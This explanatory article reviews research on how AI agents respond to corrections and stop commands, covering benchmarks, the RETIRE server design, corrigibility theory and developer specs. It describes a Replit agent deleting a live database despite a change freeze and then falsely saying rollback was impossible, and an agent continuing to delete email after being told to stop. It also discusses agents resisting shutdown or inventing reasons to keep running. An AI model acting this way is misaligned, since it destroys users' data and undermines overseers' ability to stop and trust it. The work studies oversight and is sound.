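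The agent, built on the small model Qwen3-14B, carried out household tasks in a text-based simulation. At one point, the researchers sometimes gave it an outdated description of its surroundings. The recovery step, called a refresh, had the agent look around again. The results for an immediate refresh on 106 tasks were:

| Description the agent had received | Rescues | Harms | Change in success rate |
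|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 6 | −3.8 points |
| Two steps out of date | 17 | 10 | +6.6 points |

Even when the description was wrong, a refresh did harm in ten cases. Both average effects were small enough to be due to chance. In a second set of 100 tasks, the refresh made no difference on average after a correct description and raised success by 4 points after an outdated one.

Xiao and colleagues then trained a program to decide when to refresh. It estimates the chance p₀ that the agent will succeed without a refresh and the chance p₁ that it will succeed with one, and calculates

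u = (1 − p₀)p₁ − λp₀(1 − p₁).

The first term is large when a rescue looks likely, and the second is large when harm looks likely. The researchers set λ to 2, so possible harm counts double. For example, if a refresh would raise the chance of success from 60 to 70 per cent, u is 0.4 × 0.7 − 2 × 0.6 × 0.3 = −0.08, and the program does not trigger a refresh. It does so only if u is at least zero and both an incorrect description and a failure seem likely enough.

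The researchers tested the program on 75 new tasks, running each with a correct description, two degrees of outdated description, and no description. Over the 300 runs, the program raised the success rate from 70.33 to 73.33 per cent, rescuing 11 runs and harming 2. It never interrupted an agent that had a correct description. Most of the gain came when the description was two steps out of date, where success rose from 60 to 69.3 per cent.

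A simpler program, which refreshed whenever it detected a probable error, did almost as well, with 6 rescues and no harms, a gain of 2 points. The one-point difference between the two programs could easily be chance. If a harm counts twice as much as a rescue, as in the formula, the simpler program scores 6 and the other scores 7. This experiment gives little evidence that predicting whether recovery will help works better than detecting errors, though the idea makes sense in principle.

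It is also unclear why a refresh helps. In a test with 67 tasks, Xiao and colleagues let the agent look around but hid the results from it. When the agent had been given an outdated description, this raised success by 10.4 points, compared with 13.4 for a full refresh, so most of the benefit didn't depend on the new information.

In the same test, the researchers asked some agents to reconsider their plans without looking around. This raised success by only 1.5 points after an outdated description, and lowered it by 14.9 points when the description was correct and nothing had gone wrong. For this agent, an unnecessary refresh did less harm, lowering success by 9 points.

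## How AI agents respond to being corrected in the middle of a task

In BackBench, researchers told the agent plainly that it had done harm and gave it only the job of repairing that harm. In ordinary use, an agent receives a correction while it is busy with something else. It may apply the correction to only part of its work or continue unchanged. Or it may understand the correction but be unable to stop at once without doing damage.

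### Changing the plan on a website

In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) gave six language models 165 tasks on working copies of websites, including a shop, a map and a discussion forum. A simulated user interrupted about 60 per cent of the way through each task with an addition, which supplied a missing detail, a revision, which corrected a wrong one, or a retraction, which withdrew a condition the user no longer wanted. The table shows how often each model did what the user finally asked for, and how much more text it wrote with an addition than without one.

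| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction | Extra text with an addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 54% | 52% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 41% | 39% | 22% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% | 37% | 38% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% | 26% | 30% | 20% |
| Qwen3 | 27% | 26% | 28% | 13% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22% | 18% | 19% | 3% |

When nobody told Opus about the change, it succeeded in 13 per cent of the addition tasks, 2 per cent of the revision tasks and 30 per cent of the retraction tasks, so it clearly used the messages when it received them. The study doesn't show how much the interruption reduced success, because no agent had the full request from the start. Opus may have failed many of the remaining tasks because the websites were difficult. All six models date from 2025, and newer ones probably do better.

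Corrections sometimes made agents' results worse. Across the six models, agents that were not told about a retraction still got 203 tasks right. When they were told, they failed 45 of those tasks, or 22 per cent. Some of these failures must be due to chance, since an agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. The retractions helped overall, because they also led agents to complete 181 tasks that they would otherwise have failed.

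Adapting took more text but few extra actions. With an addition, the average number of actions changed by less than one for every model. The largest increases generally came in tasks that the agent failed anyway. Haiku, for example, wrote about 2,600 more tokens in the tasks that it failed both with and without the addition. Success rates rose for about ten actions after the interruption and then levelled off, so a supervisor could take ten actions without success after an interruption as a sign that the agent needs help.

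Zou and colleagues give an example of a typical error, in which an agent updates its context but not the world state. The agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user added that the journey should start from Randyland, a museum in Pittsburgh. It acknowledged the message but left the old starting point in the map's "From" field, so it reported times for the wrong journey. In the successful run, the agent changed the field and recalculated the route before answering.

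The paper also reports that strong models cope better with late interruptions and weak models with early ones. This result is doubtful because the supporting table lists identical scores for Haiku and DeepSeek on every website at three of the four interruption points.

In another experiment, the user's first request contained several faults, which the user corrected in up to three messages. Opus succeeded in 21 per cent of tasks after one message, 36 per cent after two and 42 per cent after three. DeepSeek's success rate rose from 12 per cent after one message to 21 per cent after two, then fell to just under 21 per cent after three. The rise mostly reflects the extra information, since an agent that had received only one message still had a faulty request. In both experiments, no user told the agent to stop or sent a message that made earlier work invalid.

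### Interrupting a model while it reasons

In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, which first appeared in October 2025, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) gave open models mathematics and programming problems and interrupted their reasoning at points between 10 and 90 per cent of the way through.

A hard interruption closed the model's reasoning and made it answer. Earlier interruptions usually led to less accurate answers. The models often kept reasoning inside the answer, which could become ten times as long as usual. In programming tasks, they did this in code comments. Closing the reasoning section therefore doesn't necessarily end the reasoning, and someone who needs an immediate answer may not get one.

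Soft interruptions, which asked the model to answer faster, did little harm on easy problems but reduced accuracy by up to 30 per cent on hard ones. Most of the new errors came from what Wu and colleagues call panic, when the model drops its reasoning almost immediately and gives a wrong answer. Panic wasn't very common. In one test on competition mathematics, Qwen3-8B panicked in 3.8 per cent of runs, or 13.1 per cent when it was also told to keep its reasoning short. Still, an overseer who tells an agent to hurry in an emergency may get a worse decision than one who lets it finish thinking.

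Interruptions that changed the problem itself, as corrections do, reduced accuracy the most, by up to 60 per cent, and late changes gave the worst results. In one example, the problem gave the range of scores as 0 to y, and the user then corrected it to 1 to y. The model reread the original statement, found that it conflicted with the correction and began to treat the correction as possibly wrong. Responses of this kind accounted for roughly 80 per cent of the errors after a change.

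The researchers prevented much of this by adding a short passage, written as the model's own thought, saying it had verified that the update came from the user. This worked fully on the two easier sets of mathematics problems but only partly on competition mathematics and programming. The passage was also false, since the model hadn't verified anything, and anyone able to insert such text could make a false correction just as convincing. A better solution would be a channel that only the overseer can write to, so that the model has good reason to believe what arrives there.

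Wu and colleagues studied single answers instead of long tasks with tools. They also couldn't run the main tests on the leading commercial models, because the companies don't let outsiders intervene in a model's reasoning.

### Taking away an abandoned plan's authority

Even if a model accepts a correction at once, the system running it may still send out parts of the old plan. *Serving a Revisable World* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes RETIRE, a system that the chip company Nvidia built to deal with this. Suppose a programming agent is changing how other programs connect to a piece of software, and the user tells it to leave the connections alone and change only the code behind them. The server still holds text from the old plan waiting for delivery, and it may still be running a computation for that plan. It also holds the results of reading the existing code, which the new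 plan needs too.

When a correction arrives, an ordinary server cancels the old request and starts a new one. In 18 trials of this method, 170 tokens from cancelled requests still reached the receiving program. That is about nine per trial, which can be enough for a short command that deletes a folder.

RETIRE gives each plan a version number and attaches it to everything the plan produces. When the plan changes, the system takes five steps:

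1. It makes the new version current and rejects all output with the old number, including text already in the queue.
2. It halts the old version's computation at the next safe point.
3. It finds the finished work that both plans share, and checks that the old plan can no longer alter it.
4. It starts the new version from that work.
5. It clears away the rest of the old plan in the background.

Zhang and colleagues sum up the order as "revoke first, preserve second". If the server handed over the shared work before revoking the old plan, the old plan could keep changing that work while the new plan was using it.

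RETIRE let no output from an old plan through, and the new plan's first output arrived after 0.95 seconds instead of 1.13. That 0.18-second difference hardly matters when a person needs minutes to notice a problem. RETIRE helped much more when corrections came in quick succession. The researchers replayed the timing of 24 interruptions from the busiest two minutes in a month of records from a coding agent. With ordinary cancellation, the server delivered 40,499 tokens from abandoned plans, and only three of the nine final plans produced any output, compared with all nine under RETIRE. When nobody interrupted, RETIRE slowed the server by about 1 per cent.

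The system controls only what leaves the server. It can hold back a command to delete a folder, but if the command has already gone out, undoing it is up to the program that runs the agent. Designers could have each tool check the version number too. A mail program would then reject a message for an abandoned plan, and the only latent actions left would be those the tools had already begun.

### Two agents that carried on

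In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from the company Replit. He had ordered a freeze on all changes, but the agent ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The order had come well before the deletion, so a faster correction would not have helped. The agent could still delete the data, and nothing outside it enforced the freeze. It then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, which might have led him to treat recoverable data as lost, but he tried one and it worked. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would keep live databases separate from development ones.

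The inbox deletion that Yan describes happened in February 2026, when the researcher, Summer Yue of Meta, was using an open-source agent called OpenClaw. She quickly noticed the deletions and messaged the agent from her phone to stop, but it went on deleting until she ran to the computer and ended the process herself. She took little time to notice the problem, decide what to do and send the correction, so almost all the delay came from getting the correction to take effect. Yue thought the agent had lost her instruction to ask first when it shortened its context to make room for her large inbox. Mail services usually keep deleted messages for some weeks, so an owner who acts in time can often restore them.

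Two incidents are too few to show how often this happens, but in both, a control outside the agent would have worked better than an instruction. Lemkin needed a database that the agent could not delete, and Yue needed a stop button on her phone that ended the process.

### What corrigibility guarantees

Nothing suggests that either agent wanted to avoid correction. Researchers also worry about agents that resist because they can't reach their goals once somebody has switched them off. An agent is corrigible if it doesn't resist people's attempts to correct it or shut it down. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares and colleagues set out what this requires. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, restates their requirements as five criteria:

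- The agent shuts down when someone presses the shutdown button.
- It doesn't try to stop people from pressing the button.
- It doesn't try to press the button itself or get somebody else to.
- Any agents that it builds also obey shutdown commands.
- Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

The first criterion has no exception for cases where shutting down does harm. It also doesn't specify how an agent should shut down, so an agent driving a car might satisfy it either by braking before it switches off or by letting go of the wheel.

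In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied how to keep a learning agent from learning to avoid or seek out interruptions. Suppose a robot can sort boxes indoors or get more reward by fetching boxes from outside. When it rains, a person switches the robot off and carries it in. The robot may learn from this that going outside brings less reward, and stay indoors even on dry days. A safely interruptible agent instead learns to do what would be best if nobody ever interrupted it. Orseau and Armstrong showed that some standard learning methods already have this property and that others need only a small change.

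In their framework, an interruption temporarily replaces the agent's choice of actions with somebody else's. For the car on the bend, that could mean a controlled stop on the road instead of an immediate halt. But an agent that learns as if interruptions never happen has no reason to prepare for one. The payroll agent would have no incentive to save its list of payments in case somebody stopped it, so the designers would have to build in that step.

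Nayebi tries to satisfy all five of Soares's criteria. He first proves that an agent with a single reward can't meet them in every environment. For example, the agent might tamper with its own reward, or the reward might mistakenly count a disaster as good. He therefore gives his agent five separate scores, which are, from most to least important, for deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible changes and doing the task.

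The basic version is a one-round game. The agent can wait for a person to allow or forbid an action, act without permission (which disables the off switch), or shut itself down. Waiting scores +1 for deference, and either of the others scores −1. Suppose the weights are 43 for deference, 23 for the off switch, 22 for truthfulness, 21 for reversibility and 1 for the task, whose score lies between −10 and 10. Waiting instead of acting then gains 2 × 43 = 86 points for deference. Acting could gain at most 2 × 22 = 44 points for truthfulness, 21 for reversibility and 2 × 10 = 20 for the task, for a total of 85. It can't gain any for the off switch, because waiting leaves the switch intact. The agent therefore always waits, however useful the action would be.

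Nayebi extends the result to longer tasks and to agents that create other agents. If the agent learns its scores imperfectly, small errors lead to only a small chance of failure. In the example, though, the errors would have to be very small, because 86 is just above 85.

Deference still outweighs everything else for an agent that does harm by stopping. Nayebi proves that a corrigible agent can do more harm than good, and that a beneficial one may not be corrigible. His design is guaranteed to do at least as much good as harm on average only if the person also switches the agent off whenever the information they have favours doing so, and immediate shutdown is not harmful on average.

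The second condition is a milder form of the safe-stop assumption, and it can hold even if some stops are disastrous. For example, if stopping is worth +1 in 99 situations out of 100 and −50 in the other, the average is still positive (0.99 − 0.50 = +0.49). The condition fails if every option does harm, because shutdown is one of the options, so the guarantee doesn't cover the agent that most needs guidance about a harmful stop.

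### When obeying "stop" does harm

Suppose a payroll agent has made 600 of its 1,000 payments when somebody tells it to stop. If it halts at once, it loses the list of people it has paid. Saving the list would take two seconds.

One view is that the agent should halt immediately and report the harm. The person may know something the agent doesn't, for instance that an intruder has taken over its account and anything it saves will overwrite good records. An agent that has just been corrected also has less reason to trust its own judgement, including its view that two more seconds would be harmless. A report still gives people a chance to prevent the damage. It would help, for example, if the agent reported that 600 people have been paid, that a simple restart would pay them again, and that the bank can confirm who they are. But this works only if the agent can send the report and somebody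 reads it before the harm occurs. The car on the bend has 0.7 seconds, so a report would be useless.

The other view is that the agent should make things safe before it halts. People often say "stop" without knowing what is half finished. A passenger who shouts "stop" wants the driver to brake, not to let go of the wheel. An agent that defeats the purpose of an instruction by following it literally has misunderstood the person.

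The second view is right about many individual cases, but it's risky to let the agent decide when it applies. Suppose that in 20 of every 1,000 stop commands, an abrupt halt would do harm. The agent recognises 18 of these, but it also wrongly claims that halting is harmful in 5 per cent of the other 980, which makes 49. It then delays 67 times, and 49 of the delays, or 73 per cent, are mistakes. Let H be the average harm that a justified delay prevents, and G the average harm that a mistaken one causes. Letting the agent decide is better overall only if

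18H > 49G, or H > 2.7G.

An agent corrected in the middle of a task may say that it has to continue before it can stop safely. That might be true if it needs two seconds to save a list. It is much less likely to be true if the agent asks for another ten minutes to "leave the database in a consistent state", since almost any unfinished job fits that description. An agent with a strong drive to complete its task would also make more false claims of this kind, and people would find it hard to tell them from honest ones.

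Ordinary operating systems have a good way to stop a program that is still running. On Unix systems, an administrator can ask a program to finish by sending it a signal, and the program can respond by saving its files. If it takes too long, the administrator can send a second signal that the program cannot catch or ignore. Docker, a widely used tool for running programs in isolation, sends the second signal after ten seconds by default.

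An agent could have the same arrangement. Its designers would write and test a closing routine in advance, such as saving the list or braking within the lane. A program outside the agent would enforce a time limit, and a second command would end everything at once. Version numbers would make this even safer. The system could revoke the original plan immediately and give the closing routine its own version number, with permission for only a few actions. The agent could then save the list of payments but not send payment 601.

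An agent that has no routine for stopping safely should normally halt and report. Halting will sometimes cause avoidable harm, but it means people can reliably stop the agent. In a car or a walking robot, that harm is too serious to accept, so designers shouldn't release one until "stop" triggers a controlled stop.

### What developers ask of their models

In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to generally prioritize not undermining human oversight, even over its other ethical commitments. The reason is that training may have left a model with mistaken beliefs or flawed values that it can't detect. Claude may object, and may refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but it shouldn't use deception or sabotage to avoid being shut down.

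OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. The new version includes a principle that models should cooperate with people who monitor, correct or stop them, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

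OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* also argues for obedience on different grounds: if the company trained models to obey only the instructions it thought good for society, it would be settling moral questions for everybody. This is a good reason for a model not to overrule its users' values, but it is a weaker reason to obey when the user and the model want the same thing and the user doesn't know that a payment list is about to disappear.

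Anthropic tells Claude to be especially careful with destructive actions, because the moment before one is usually when pausing for human confirmation is most worth the delay. This fits the argument for waiting before an irreversible step. OpenAI asks models to respect firm safety boundaries and consider the foreseeable consequences of their actions, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Losing the payment list is a foreseeable consequence of halting, so an agent could read this as a reason to save the list first.

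The companies also approach half-finished work differently. A version of Anthropic's guidance that became public in late 2025 compared Claude to a surgeon, who should decline an operation they have doubts about instead of stopping in the middle. This is sensible advice for an agent with its own doubts, but it doesn't cover a person ordering the surgeon to stop after the first cut. OpenAI's approach has the model infer what people want from context as well as their words. Someone who halts the payroll run presumably wants no more payments but would be glad to keep the list. However, a model allowed to interpret "stop" this way may also interpret it too generously.

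In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He objects that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The payroll agent would be a better example, especially if the answer specified which actions the agent may still take after "stop" and for how many seconds.
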